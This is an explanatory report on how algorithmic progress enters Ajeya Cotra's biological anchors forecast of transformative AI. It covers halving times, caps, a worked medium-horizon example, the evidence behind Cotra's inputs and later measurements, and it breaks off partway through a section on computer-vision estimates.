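# Algorithmic progress in the biological anchors forecast: falling compute requirements for transformative AI

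## What does it mean for software progress to lower the compute that AI needs?

The biological anchors forecast is an estimate of when transformative AI might arrive. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated it as a draft in 2020. It compares the computation needed to train a transformative AI system with the computation a developer can afford. The requirement falls as researchers find better algorithms, while the affordable amount rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. The forecast date is when the affordable amount reaches the requirement.

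Transformative AI means AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra described this as economic growth becoming ten times faster, so that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of about every 25. This definition doesn't specify what the software looks like, so the compute it would need is hard to estimate. Cotra therefore narrowed the definition to a "transformative model", a single AI model that would have this effect if many copies of it ran at once.

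Such a model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random. During training, a computer feeds the network examples, compares its output with the right answer and adjusts the parameters so that the next output is a little closer. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a layperson's guide to Cotra's method, gives the example of telling dogs from cats. It is hard to write exact instructions for this, but a network can learn it from a million labelled photographs. The process that turns random parameters into a finished model is called a training run.

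The arithmetic done in training is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. (FLOP/s measures speed.) Because the totals are so large, researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, the largest training run of 2019 by Cotra's estimate. A run of 10^25 FLOP would be two orders of magnitude larger.

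### The question and the six anchors

AI forecasts based on the brain's computing power go back at least to the 1990s. Ray Kurzweil and others estimated how powerful a computer the brain is, extrapolated the falling price of chips, and expected human-level AI once hardware that powerful cost $1,000 or $10,000. Cotra told Filan that those forecasts tended to land between 2010 and 2030, and that she thought they had left out much of the expense. A computer as powerful as a brain is no use without the right program, and in machine learning, finding that program requires a training run, which also costs money.

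*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) aims to estimate the year in which an AI project could first obtain enough computation to train a transformative model.

Nobody knows how much computation transformative AI would need. Cotra used six hypotheses, called anchors, that each tie the amount to a biological quantity. Three of them differ only in the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. For a language model that predicts the next word, this takes one word. For a StarCraft program, it may take a ten-minute game. For an animal under natural selection, it takes years, until the animal has reproduced or failed to.

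- Lifetime anchor: training takes an amount of computation in proportion to what a human brain performs between birth and age 32, with a generous allowance for the inefficiency of present algorithms.
- Short-horizon neural network anchor: training takes what today's methods would need for a network somewhat larger than the human brain, with a horizon between one second and about 17 minutes.
- Medium-horizon neural network anchor: the same network, with a horizon between 17 minutes and about twelve days.
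- Long-horizon neural network anchor: the same network again, with a horizon between twelve days and about 32 years.
- Genome anchor: the network computes as much per second as in the neural network anchors, but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (about 750 million), and its horizon is at least a year.
- Evolution anchor: training takes as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons.

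(The seconds and years here are "subjective". One subjective second is however long a model takes to process what a human would take in during one second, which for a language model is three or four words.)

An example from Cotra shows how strongly the horizon affects training compute. She considered a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds, and a model between a bee and a mouse in brainpower, running on 10^11 FLOP per second. Her rule for data requirements then implies roughly 6 × 10^10 separate hours of practice. Multiplying the three numbers gives a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which she priced at $200 million. With a horizon of a year instead of an hour, the same calculation would give a total nearly 9,000 times as large.

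The anchors' central estimates range from about 10^28 FLOP for the lifetime anchor to 10^41 FLOP for the evolution anchor. Each figure is the compute a developer would need to build transformative AI using only the algorithms known in 2020.

Most of that range was unaffordable at the time. Karnofsky put the cost of training a model ten times the size of a human brain, on tasks that take days to months of thought, at around a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth. In Cotra's forecast, three trends make more of the range affordable over time. According to the visual summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, she projected that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also projected that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, and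 that algorithms would improve, so that the same result would take less computation each year.

### One curve, two readings

The last of those trends is the least tangible. We can tell that a chip has become cheaper from its price, but it is less clear what it means for an algorithm to become, say, ten times better.

A graph can plot how capable AI models are, by any chosen test, against the computation used to train them, with computation on the horizontal axis in orders of magnitude. Models that use the same algorithms form a rising line. A better method, such as a new network design or a way of filtering junk out of the training data, reaches any given level of capability with less computation, so the whole line moves to the left. Epoch AI, in a 2026 newsletter on software progress, defines the distance it moves as the compute efficiency gain.

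Suppose the line moves by one order of magnitude, and the old method took 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score. A developer who wants only that score now needs 10^23 FLOP. The compute requirement, meaning the training computation needed to reach a fixed capability with a given year's algorithms, has fallen tenfold.

If a developer still uses 10^24 FLOP after the same discovery, the resulting model lands higher on the graph, at a level the old method would have needed 10^25 FLOP to reach. Researchers say that effective compute has risen tenfold. Effective compute is the physical training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained since some base year.

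These are two descriptions of one change. Let R be the requirement with 2020 algorithms, E the efficiency gained since 2020, and C the physical computation a developer can buy. The project is affordable when

C ≥ R / E, or equivalently when E × C ≥ R.

A forecast can represent a tenfold gain from software progress by dividing the compute requirement by ten or multiplying the compute budget by ten, with the same result. Cotra lowers the requirement. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, a later and similar forecast, instead starts from the "physical FLOP" that money can buy and adjusts that figure.

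Epoch AI uses two OpenAI language models as a case study of the shift. GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about the same amount of training computation, but the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. Since the computation is about equal, the improvement has to come from the algorithms, the data, or both.

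The usual name, "algorithmic progress", is slightly inaccurate because better training data also lowers the compute requirement, just as a better network design does. In practice, it is hard to tell the two apart from outside. The synonym "software progress" avoids this problem.

The equivalence holds only if the line moves left without changing its slope. If a new method helps large training runs more than small ones, the reduction in compute at the old score differs from the boost at the old amount of compute, so "ten times better" is meaningful only at a stated scale. Some improvements also work in only one direction. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, which can greatly reduce the compute needed to match an existing level of capability. It doesn't let anyone surpass the best models so far with the same compute, because someone has to train the larger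 model first. Transformative AI requires a level of capability that no model had reached when Cotra wrote, so reductions of this type matter less to a forecast of it than they seem to.

### Halving times and yearly gains

Cotra expresses the pace of algorithmic progress as a halving time: the number of years in which the compute requirement falls by half. Much of the later literature gives a yearly multiple instead, such as "three times a year". The two are easy to convert. If the requirement halves every h years, then after t years it stands at R × 2^(−t/h). Over a single year it shrinks by a factor of

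g = 2^(1/h),

and going the other way, h = 1 / log₂(g). With a halving time of two years, for instance, g is the square root of 2, or 1.41. Two years of that give 1.41 × 1.41 = 2, as they should.

| Halving time | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Total fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 1.22× | 11.6 years | 7× |
| 2 years | 1.41× | 6.6 years | 32× |
| 16 months | 1.68× | 4.4 years | 180× |
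| 8 months | 2.8× | 2.2 years | 33,000× |
| 3.6 months | about 10× | 1 year | about 10 billion× |

Small differences in the yearly pace become large over a decade. Gains of 1.22 and 1.41 times a year cut the compute requirement by factors of 7 and 32 after ten years. At the fast end, the last column isn't believable as a forecast for any ten-year period, so a model that uses such a pace needs some limit on how long it can last.

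Cotra assumes that the compute needed halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's assumptions with those of a forecasting tournament. The Epoch AI newsletter's best guess is that software progress has recently cut the compute needed by a factor of around 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, which corresponds to halving times from one year down to about two months. The slowest rate in that interval is still twice as fast as the fastest rate in Cotra's range.

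### What came out of the model

Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it and combined the result with the three trends. This gave a probability of about 8% that the computation for a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reaches 50% in 2052, but she rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she announced the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the particular estimates were "very much in flux".

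These probabilities are about when the computation to train a transformative model becomes affordable, which is used as a proxy for when transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI could arrive earlier if a collection of specialised systems transforms the economy before any single model could, or later if the computation is available but suitable training data and environments are not. The probabilities cannot exceed 90%, because Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that training would take more computation than even the evolution anchor implies. She assumed that in that case transformative AI would not come this century.

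This report focuses on algorithmic progress because anyone with data on past models can try to measure its pace, and several groups have. Cotra told Filan that the brain's computing power was the most important input and the effective horizon length was second. But both are hard to observe, and people can disagree about them for years without any new evidence.

Algorithmic progress also substitutes for money, since a tenfold efficiency gain turns a $100 billion training run into a $10 billion one. Because the gain compounds, a modest error in the yearly rate can grow into several orders of magnitude over the decades that the forecast covers. Hadshar notes that Cotra spent very little time on this input. That makes it an obvious candidate to explain why the median of 2050 now looks late, as Scott Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

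## How does the biological anchors model turn a halving time and a cap into a date?

The model consists of a Python notebook and a spreadsheet, which Cotra published with the report. The notebook produces the 2020 compute requirements, and the spreadsheet turns them into a probability for each year. Each anchor has two settings for algorithmic progress, a halving time and a cap. The cap is the largest total reduction in the compute requirement that the model allows, in orders of magnitude.

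### How the requirement falls

Let R₀ be an anchor's compute requirement in the starting year t₀, h its halving time in years and M its cap. In year t, the requirement is

R(t) = R₀ × 2^(−(t − t₀)/h)

until it has dropped by M orders of magnitude. After that it stays at its floor, R₀ × 10^(−M). Setting the two expressions equal shows how long the fall lasts: h × M × log₂(10) years, or about 3.3 × h × M. With a halving time of two years and a cap of three orders of magnitude, the requirement reaches its floor after about 20 years.

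Cotra's year-by-year forecast starts in 2025 because, Epoch AI explains, she expected training runs to grow very quickly between 2020 and 2025 and more slowly afterwards. The spreadsheet has a setting that raises or lowers each anchor's 2025 compute requirement relative to 2020, but the default is zero, so the forecast leaves out five years of algorithmic progress. At a halving time of two years, that progress would have cut the requirement by a factor of nearly six.

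Cotra's values for each anchor are below. The last column isn't hers. It follows from the formula with a 2025 start.

| Anchor | Halving time | Cap (orders of magnitude) | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Median requirement by 2100 (FLOP) | Year it reaches the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 | 10^28 | 10^26 | 2048 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 2 | 10^31 | 3 × 10^29 | 2045 |
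| Genome | 3 years | 3 | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^30 | 2055 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3 | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^31 | 2045 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 4 | 10^38 | 10^34 | 2052 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 | 10^41 | 10^36 | 2058 |

Cotra tended to assign faster progress and larger caps to anchors with higher requirements, because she thought lower requirements left less room for improvement. She based the halving times on measurements of progress in image recognition and a few other fields, then lengthened them.

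The short-horizon figures don't quite match their cap of two orders of magnitude, since a fall from 10^31 to 3 × 10^29 is only about 1.5. The most likely explanation is rounding, because a starting value near 3 × 10^31 would fit. The medians are approximate in any case. Epoch AI gives 10^32 for the short-horizon anchor, 10^33 for the genome anchor and 10^37 for the long-horizon anchor.

By this formula, every anchor reaches its floor by 2058, so the forecast includes no steady algorithmic progress in its last four decades.

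The formula also simplifies how progress ends: the requirement keeps halving at the same rate until it reaches its floor, then abruptly stops falling. If good ideas get harder to find near the floor, the requirement would level off gradually instead. The difference is small for an anchor that becomes affordable long before it reaches its floor, but it matters for the medium-horizon anchor, which becomes affordable at almost the same time as it reaches its floor.

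### From a requirement to a probability

The medians in the table come from very wide probability distributions. For the neural network anchors, all three factors in the video-game calculation are uncertain: the model's running speed, the horizon length and the amount of training data.

The amount of data depends on the number of parameters, which Cotra estimated from the running speed. She assumed that a transformative model would perform about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input. Based on human reaction times and reading speeds, Cotra guessed that a transformative model would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Each parameter would then account for between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per second, which implies between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She chose a distribution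 centred on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

The parameter count alone could plausibly vary by four orders of magnitude, and each neural network anchor covers horizon lengths spanning another three. The combined distribution of 2020 compute requirements across all six anchors spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*.

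Algorithmic progress shifts each anchor's distribution toward lower compute requirements without changing its shape, so if the median falls tenfold, every other percentile does too. For each year, the spreadsheet compares the shifted distribution with C(t), the computation a developer can afford that year. The share of the distribution at or below C(t) is the probability that the training run is affordable by then, if that anchor is right.

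The spreadsheet then combines the anchors:

P(t) = w₁ × S₁(t) + w₂ × S₂(t) + … + w₆ × S₆(t)

Here S is the affordable share of an anchor's distribution, and w is the probability Cotra gave that anchor. Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) lists her weights as 5% for the lifetime anchor, 20% for short horizon, 30% for medium horizon, 15% for long horizon, and 10% each for genome and evolution. (Epoch AI's summary swaps the short-horizon and long-horizon weights.) For example, in the year when the medium-horizon median becomes affordable, half of that distribution lies at or below C(t), so the anchor adds 0.30 × 0.5, or 15 percentage points, to the total.

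Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that the compute requirement is above every anchor, and the model treats algorithmic progress on that 10% separately. In a passage that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes, Cotra distinguishes steady improvement from a "breakthrough" that would make an impossibly large training run broadly feasible. Halving times describe only steady improvement. For breakthroughs, the spreadsheet has two other inputs, the probability that the requirement exceeds every anchor in 2025 and the same probability in 2100. One published copy sets these to 10% and 3%, so the highest probability the model could give rises from 90% in 2025 to 97% in 2100.

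### What a developer can afford

The affordable amount of computation, C(t), is the budget for the largest training run multiplied by the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. Cotra's main inputs, in 2020 dollars, are:

- A dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. This amount doubles every 2.5 years, up to a maximum of 10^24.
- The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
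- That economy grows by 3% a year.

The spending figures come partly from company finances. Hadshar recounts that Cotra estimated, based on large technology companies' cash and borrowing capacity, that an AI company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a transformative project by 2040. She thought a whole project might cost two to ten times as much as the computation for its final training run, because it also includes salaries, data and smaller experiments. That left about $100 billion for the final run. The ceiling of 1% of GDP is based on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years.

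Sources differ on how fast spending grows. The spreadsheet's template and Epoch AI's summary both have it doubling every two years, but Hadshar's comparison gives 2.5 years. Cotra's endpoints, $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, imply 6.6 doublings in 15 years, or one every 2.3 years, which she described as about two.

Cotra considered the price forecast the least reliable of her quantitative estimates, and trusted it less after about 2040. By 2022 she had raised the 2025 figure to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, almost ten times the original. Hadshar lists three reasons for the increase: the original price was for a chip that was already becoming outdated in 2020, large companies pay less than the public rental price, and developers had learned to keep their chips in use more of the time.

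### A worked example

The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight, so its median is a good test case. With the original inputs, a developer in 2025 can afford

$1 billion × 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The median requirement is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which is 75 million times the affordable amount. Since log₂(75,000,000) is 26.2, doublings of the affordable amount and halvings of the requirement have to total about 26.

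Each year, cheaper chips close the gap by 1/2.5 = 0.4 doublings, larger budgets by 1/2 = 0.5, and better algorithms by another 0.5, for a total of 1.4. If none of these trends slowed, the gap of 26.2 doublings would close in 26.2 / 1.4 = 18.7 years, during 2043.

Before that happens, though, spending reaches its ceiling. One percent of US GDP is about $210 billion, growing by 3% a year. Spending catches up with it after n years, where

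2^(n/2) = 210 × 1.03^n.

The solution is n = 16.9, or late 2041, when the largest training run costs about $346 billion. From then on, budgets grow only as fast as the economy and add 0.04 doublings a year instead of 0.5, so the total pace drops from 1.4 doublings a year to 0.94. By then the trends have covered 23.6 of the 26.2 doublings needed, and the remaining 2.5 take another 2.7 years. The training run becomes affordable 19.6 years after the start, in about 2045.

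| Years after 2025 | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable (FLOP) | Required (FLOP) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^34 | 75 million× |
| 10 | 6.4 × 10^18 | $32 billion | 2.0 × 10^29 | 9.4 × 10^32 | 4,600× |
| 16.9 | 4.3 × 10^19 | $346 billion | 1.5 × 10^31 | 8.7 × 10^31 | 5.8× |
| 19.6 | 9.1 × 10^19 | $375 billion | 3.4 × 10^31 | 3.4 × 10^31 | none |

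Better algorithms account for 9.8 doublings, slightly more than budgets at 8.5 or chips at 7.8.

The disagreement over spending hardly affects this result. If budgets double every 2.5 years instead of every two, they grow more slowly but don't reach the ceiling, and the date comes about eight months later.

The formula's abrupt stop at the cap matters more. When the training run becomes affordable, algorithms have cut the requirement by a factor of about 880, out of the 1,000 that the cap allows. The requirement would reach its floor only four months later. If progress instead started at the same speed but slowed in proportion to the room left under the cap, the requirement would fall by 1.9 orders of magnitude after 20 years, not three. The training run would then become affordable around 2050.

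Past 2045 the gap closes much more slowly for any anchor that has reached its floor. With budgets at their ceiling too, only cheaper chips and economic growth remain, and together they give 0.44 doublings a year. An order of magnitude that took 2.4 years in the 2030s now takes 7.5. The same arithmetic for the other medians, with the abrupt version of the cap, gives these dates:

| Anchor | Weight | Median becomes affordable |
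|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | about 2029 |
| Short horizon | 20% | about 2037 |
| Genome | 10% | about 2045 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | about 2045 |
| Long horizon | 15% | about 2063 |
| Evolution | 10% | about 2078 |

This helps to explain why the full model gives a median of 2052 when its most heavily weighted anchor gives 2045. In 2045, the genome and medium-horizon anchors contribute half of their combined weight, or 20 percentage points, and the lifetime and short-horizon anchors add at most 25, for a total of no more than 45%. The rest of the probability needed to reach 50% has to come from the low ends of the long-horizon and evolution distributions, or from more of the medium-horizon one, and the compute those require takes several more years to become affordable.

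### Single values for uncertain trends

The model uses a probability distribution for the compute that transformative AI would have required in 2020, but a single number for each halving time, cap, and chip price or spending input. The spread in the forecast therefore reflects uncertainty about the 2020 requirement, and very little of the uncertainty about how fast that requirement will fall.

Hobbhahn argues that this makes the model overconfident. He thinks the halving times for compute prices and algorithmic progress should be distributions that change over time. His adaptation of the model kept single values, so he adjusted for the missing uncertainty by hand. With his best-guess inputs, the model gave a 10% chance that the computation would be available by about 2025, a 50% chance by 2036 and a 75% chance by 2052. His personal estimates for the same probabilities were 2028, 2041 and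 2058, a slightly wider spread.

If the medium-horizon halving time were three years instead of two, the requirement in 2045 would be only one order of magnitude higher, which is small compared with the 20 orders of magnitude the distribution covers. But errors in the six halving times are unlikely to cancel out, because Cotra derived them all from the same few measurements. If those measurements are a poor guide to transformative AI, all six distributions move too slowly or too quickly together, and the probability for every year is wrong in the same direction.

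Cotra published conservative and aggressive forecasts alongside her best guess, and readers could enter their own numbers in the spreadsheet, but the headline probabilities use only the best-guess inputs. Scott Alexander suggests in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that if the model had used distributions instead of single values, a formal sensitivity analysis could have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. The forecast might then have given more probability to very early dates.

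The effect of uncertainty about the halving time would depend on the caps. The lifetime and short-horizon medians become affordable well before they reach the floors set by their caps, so faster progress would bring their dates forward. The medium-horizon median has nearly reached its floor by the time it becomes affordable, so faster progress could lower it only slightly further, while slower progress would delay the date by years. For that anchor, uncertainty about the halving time would mostly add later dates unless the cap were uncertain too.

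## Where did the halving times of two to three and a half years come from?

Cotra had two main sources for the pace of algorithmic progress, an OpenAI study of image recognition from May 2020 and a 2013 report that mostly covered older kinds of software. The OpenAI study gave a halving time of 16 months, which she lengthened by judgment to between two and three and a half years. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she wrote that of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

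### Sixteen networks and one fixed target

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much computation newer networks needed to reach a fixed score. Machine-learning researchers usually report progress as a new record score, regardless of the computation used.

Hernandez and Brown's target was the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet labels photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with about 1.28 million training images. When they retrained it, it ranked the correct label in its top five 79.1% of the time.

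They compared 16 networks. For most of them, they took open-source code, kept the recommended settings with few changes, and counted the computation up to the point where the network matched AlexNet. (The figures for EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient of the 16, came from its developers.) The count is a product of three numbers: the FLOP per image, the number of images in one pass through the collection, and the number of passes. AlexNet needed 90 passes at 0.77 billion FLOP per image, while EfficientNet-b0 needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The images are the same for both, so the ratio is

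(90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) = 44.

Six of the networks, including AlexNet, were the most efficient known when they came out. The dates below are from a companion post by OpenAI.

| Network | Date | Passes needed | Training computation (FLOP) | Reduction since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 2.7 × 10^17 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 6.1 × 10^16 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 2.4 × 10^16 | 11× |
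| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 6.0 × 10^15 | 44× |

(These totals are three times the simple product, presumably because they include the work of calculating how to adjust the parameters after each image.)

The data support the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown report. A 44-fold fall over 84 months is about 5.46 halvings (2^5.46 ≈ 44), or one every 15.4 months. Fitting a straight line to all six points on a logarithmic scale gives just under 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, would have made hardware 11 times more efficient.

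The 44-fold gain is less solid because it depends on when AlexNet's developers stopped training. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and the other 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped at 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain, and the halving time would change only slightly, to about 17 months.

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, had a larger effect. With the standard settings, many newer networks matched AlexNet on the 31st pass, when the learning rate drops tenfold. Hernandez and Brown made the learning rate fall smoothly for every network they trained except AlexNet, and this often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. A factor of four equals two halvings, and the total was five and a half.

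### What six vision models could establish

The study gives good evidence that better algorithms greatly reduced the compute needed for one much-studied task, and that over these seven years they contributed more than better chips did. The pace of improvement also didn't depend much on the accuracy level. For a harder ImageNet target, the 92.9% accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 17 months.

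The halving time depended on the task. In translation from English to French, the transformer, the network design now behind most language models, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less computation, which is a halving time of six months. A second translation comparison and one for the board game Go each gave four months, and one for the video game Dota 2 gave 25 days. Hernandez and Brown put less weight on the two games, where the periods were short and the gains came mostly from single research groups. Still, Cotra started from image recognition, the slowest area they measured. The argument for using it is that it had by far the longest record.

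The authors didn't know how far any of these rates would generalise. All their tasks had attracted heavy investment, and researchers already agreed that progress on them had been large. Most of the techniques the authors credited for this progress, such as better-organised connections between layers, aren't specific to images, but the authors thought they might bring only small gains on some other tasks, including certain kinds of reasoning.

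There is also a large gap in scale between AlexNet's training run, which took less than 10^18 FLOP, and the median requirement for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, which is 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The data don't show whether an improvement found at the first scale would help as much at the second. The forecast also extended a trend measured over seven years for 20 years or more, until each anchor reached its cap.

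A more basic limitation is that the method can only measure catch-up progress, the fall in computation needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. It therefore leaves out any reduction in computation that AlexNet itself achieved over earlier methods. Researchers in 2012 could in principle have scaled up older methods to the same accuracy, perhaps with an enormous amount of computation, but nobody measured how much that would have taken. Hernandez and Brown give the example of DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games. They guess that scaling it up to play Go as well as AlphaGo, DeepMind's later Go program, could easily have taken at least 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo did.

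They argue that such first-time gains probably account for more of the progress than the gains they could observe, and may be worth a factor of 100 or more. If the true gain in image recognition had been 100 times larger, which would make it 4,400-fold over the seven years, the halving time would have been about seven months. A forecast of transformative AI needs the rate at which better algorithms contribute to new capabilities.

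However, the totals include only the final training run. EfficientNet was designed using an automated search over possible network designs, which also takes computation. Counting all the computation spent on development would show a smaller gain for the last point in the table.

### Solvers, chess programs and other older evidence

Hernandez and Brown also looked at a much longer record from outside machine learning. A mixed integer program is an optimisation problem in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send along each route. Companies sell software that solves these problems, so researchers can run releases from different years on the same hardware. On a benchmark of 1,892 such problems, the solving time halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017.

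This at least shows that software can improve exponentially for two decades. But the man who built the benchmark ran Gurobi, which made one of the solvers, so he had an incentive to show large gains. The benchmark also stopped any attempt still running after 30,000 seconds, about eight hours, and recorded that as the solving time. Early solvers hit this limit more often, which made them look faster than they were, so the true improvement may have been faster. Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field where measured progress was greater over the period, so the benchmark is a poor guide to the typical case. It also measures how fast a finished program runs, whereas Cotra needed to know how much computation it takes to train a model.

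The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it to help understand how quickly an AI might improve itself. According to MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, the domains were programs that solve logic problems, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, mixed integer programming, and some forms of machine learning. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware had. The algorithmic gains came mostly from small improvements that added up to a fairly smooth curve, though the data were often noisy.

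Cotra gave two reasons for not examining these results in detail. Grace wrote largely before the deep learning boom and mostly about other kinds of software. The findings are also hard to convert into the quantity used in the model, the yearly fall in the computation required for a fixed task. For chess and Go, for example, Grace estimated how many rating points a program gains when hardware speed doubles, and attributed the rest of the historical improvement to software. A forecaster would still have to convert software's share of progress into a halving time.

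Cotra relied instead on Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy who knew the results and judged them consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. A rough conversion gives longer halving times of 18 to 48 months, if hardware performance doubles every 18 to 24 months and algorithmic gains are 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains.

The fast end of Christiano's range matches the solver trend, but the two may not be independent, because Hernandez and Brown extended Grace's analysis of the same field to make their solver comparison. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence for AI forecasting, points out that mixed integer programming drew attention only after its performance had improved so much, and that other optimisation problems improved less consistently. Grace also suggested treating the six domains as an optimistic sample, since people notice the problems on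 which progress is fast.

### From 16 months to two years or more

Cotra used the measured halving times as starting points and, in her words, chose to "shade them upward". She gave two reasons:

- The measurements come from narrow tasks with clear benchmarks that researchers can optimise directly, while progress towards a transformative model has to come through proxies, because nobody has one to test improvements on.
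- A transformative model may need several partly independent abilities, such as vision, language and motor control, and halving its compute requirement might take progress on all of them.

No formula connects these reasons to the final numbers. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust, or whether to adjust at all. She expected many readers to want different values, and some to prefer values that imply faster progress than the measurements showed.

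Hernandez and Brown measured a halving time of 16 months. Halving times of two and three and a half years are 1.5 and 2.6 times as long. Without a cap, 20 years of progress would lower a compute requirement by a factor of about 33,000 at a 16-month halving time, about 1,000 at two years, and about 50 at three and a half years.

Most of the adjusted values are still within Christiano's range, though the short-horizon and genome anchors are at its slow end. Only the lifetime anchor, at 42 months, is slower than every figure Cotra cited.

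The differences in halving time between anchors have even less empirical support. Cotra assumed that higher requirements fall faster, and the closest thing to a test of this in Hernandez and Brown's data is the comparison between the two ImageNet targets. The harder target needed far more computation, but its halving time was 17 months, compared with 16 months for the easier one.

Hernandez and Brown concluded that the image-recognition trend probably understated algorithmic progress for AI systems trained with close to the largest amounts of computation in 2018. They cited faster progress in translation and games, and gains their method couldn't observe. Cotra made the opposite judgment, but about a different target, a model that can transform the economy, so both could be right. The data supported a correction in either direction, though, and Cotra's best guess includes only the one that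 slows progress.

### Breakthroughs

These halving times describe what Cotra called incremental progress. In her model, breakthroughs can only reduce the 10% probability that transformative AI requires more compute than any of the anchors suggests.

Cotra describes two ways the requirement could be that high. Existing training methods might get stuck on poor solutions however large the run, or the model might need to be far larger, or need far more data, than she assumed. She thought neither likely, partly because machine learning had already done much better than evolution on comparable tasks. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than she estimated all animal nervous systems perform in one second. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were something like tiny jellyfish. She thought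 a 25% chance would also be defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50% or more.

Breakthroughs therefore have little influence on the median. In one published copy of the spreadsheet, they can add seven percentage points by 2100, but only about two of those by 2050 if the decline is steady.

The model has no separate way to represent a sudden large gain within an anchor. If one discovery cut the medium-horizon requirement a hundredfold in a year, a user would have to shorten the halving time or lower the starting requirement by hand. Even the incremental progress in image recognition was uneven. GoogLeNet brought a 4.3-fold gain in one step, no network beat it for two and a half years, and then three new records followed within 15 months.

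## What have later measurements found about the rate of progress?

Since 2020, researchers have measured algorithmic progress on many more models, most of them language models. Their central estimates imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 to 60 a year, halving every two to eight months. That is faster than the 16-month halving time Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition, and much faster than the two to three and a half years in Cotra's forecast. Much of the wide variation among the estimates comes from the choice of method.

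### Fitting a line or fitting a scaling law

A researcher can repeat Hernandez and Brown's comparison without retraining anything, given a list of models with their release dates, test scores and training computation. The researcher selects every model above a chosen score and keeps those that used less computation than any earlier one in that group. They then plot the remaining models' computation on a logarithmic scale against release date and fit a straight line. If the line drops by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, the compute requirement is falling by a factor of 10^1.2, or about 16, each year.

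This line method assumes very little, but its result depends on the chosen score. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied it to image recognition at several levels of accuracy. For networks that get 60% of photographs right on the first guess, slightly worse than AlexNet, the compute requirement halved every 7.7 months. At 80% accuracy it halved every 6.7 months. At 88%, about the level of the best networks at the time, it halved every 0.67 months, or 20 days. Algorithms were not improving that fast, and the figure probably reflects having too few networks near the record to fit a sensible line.

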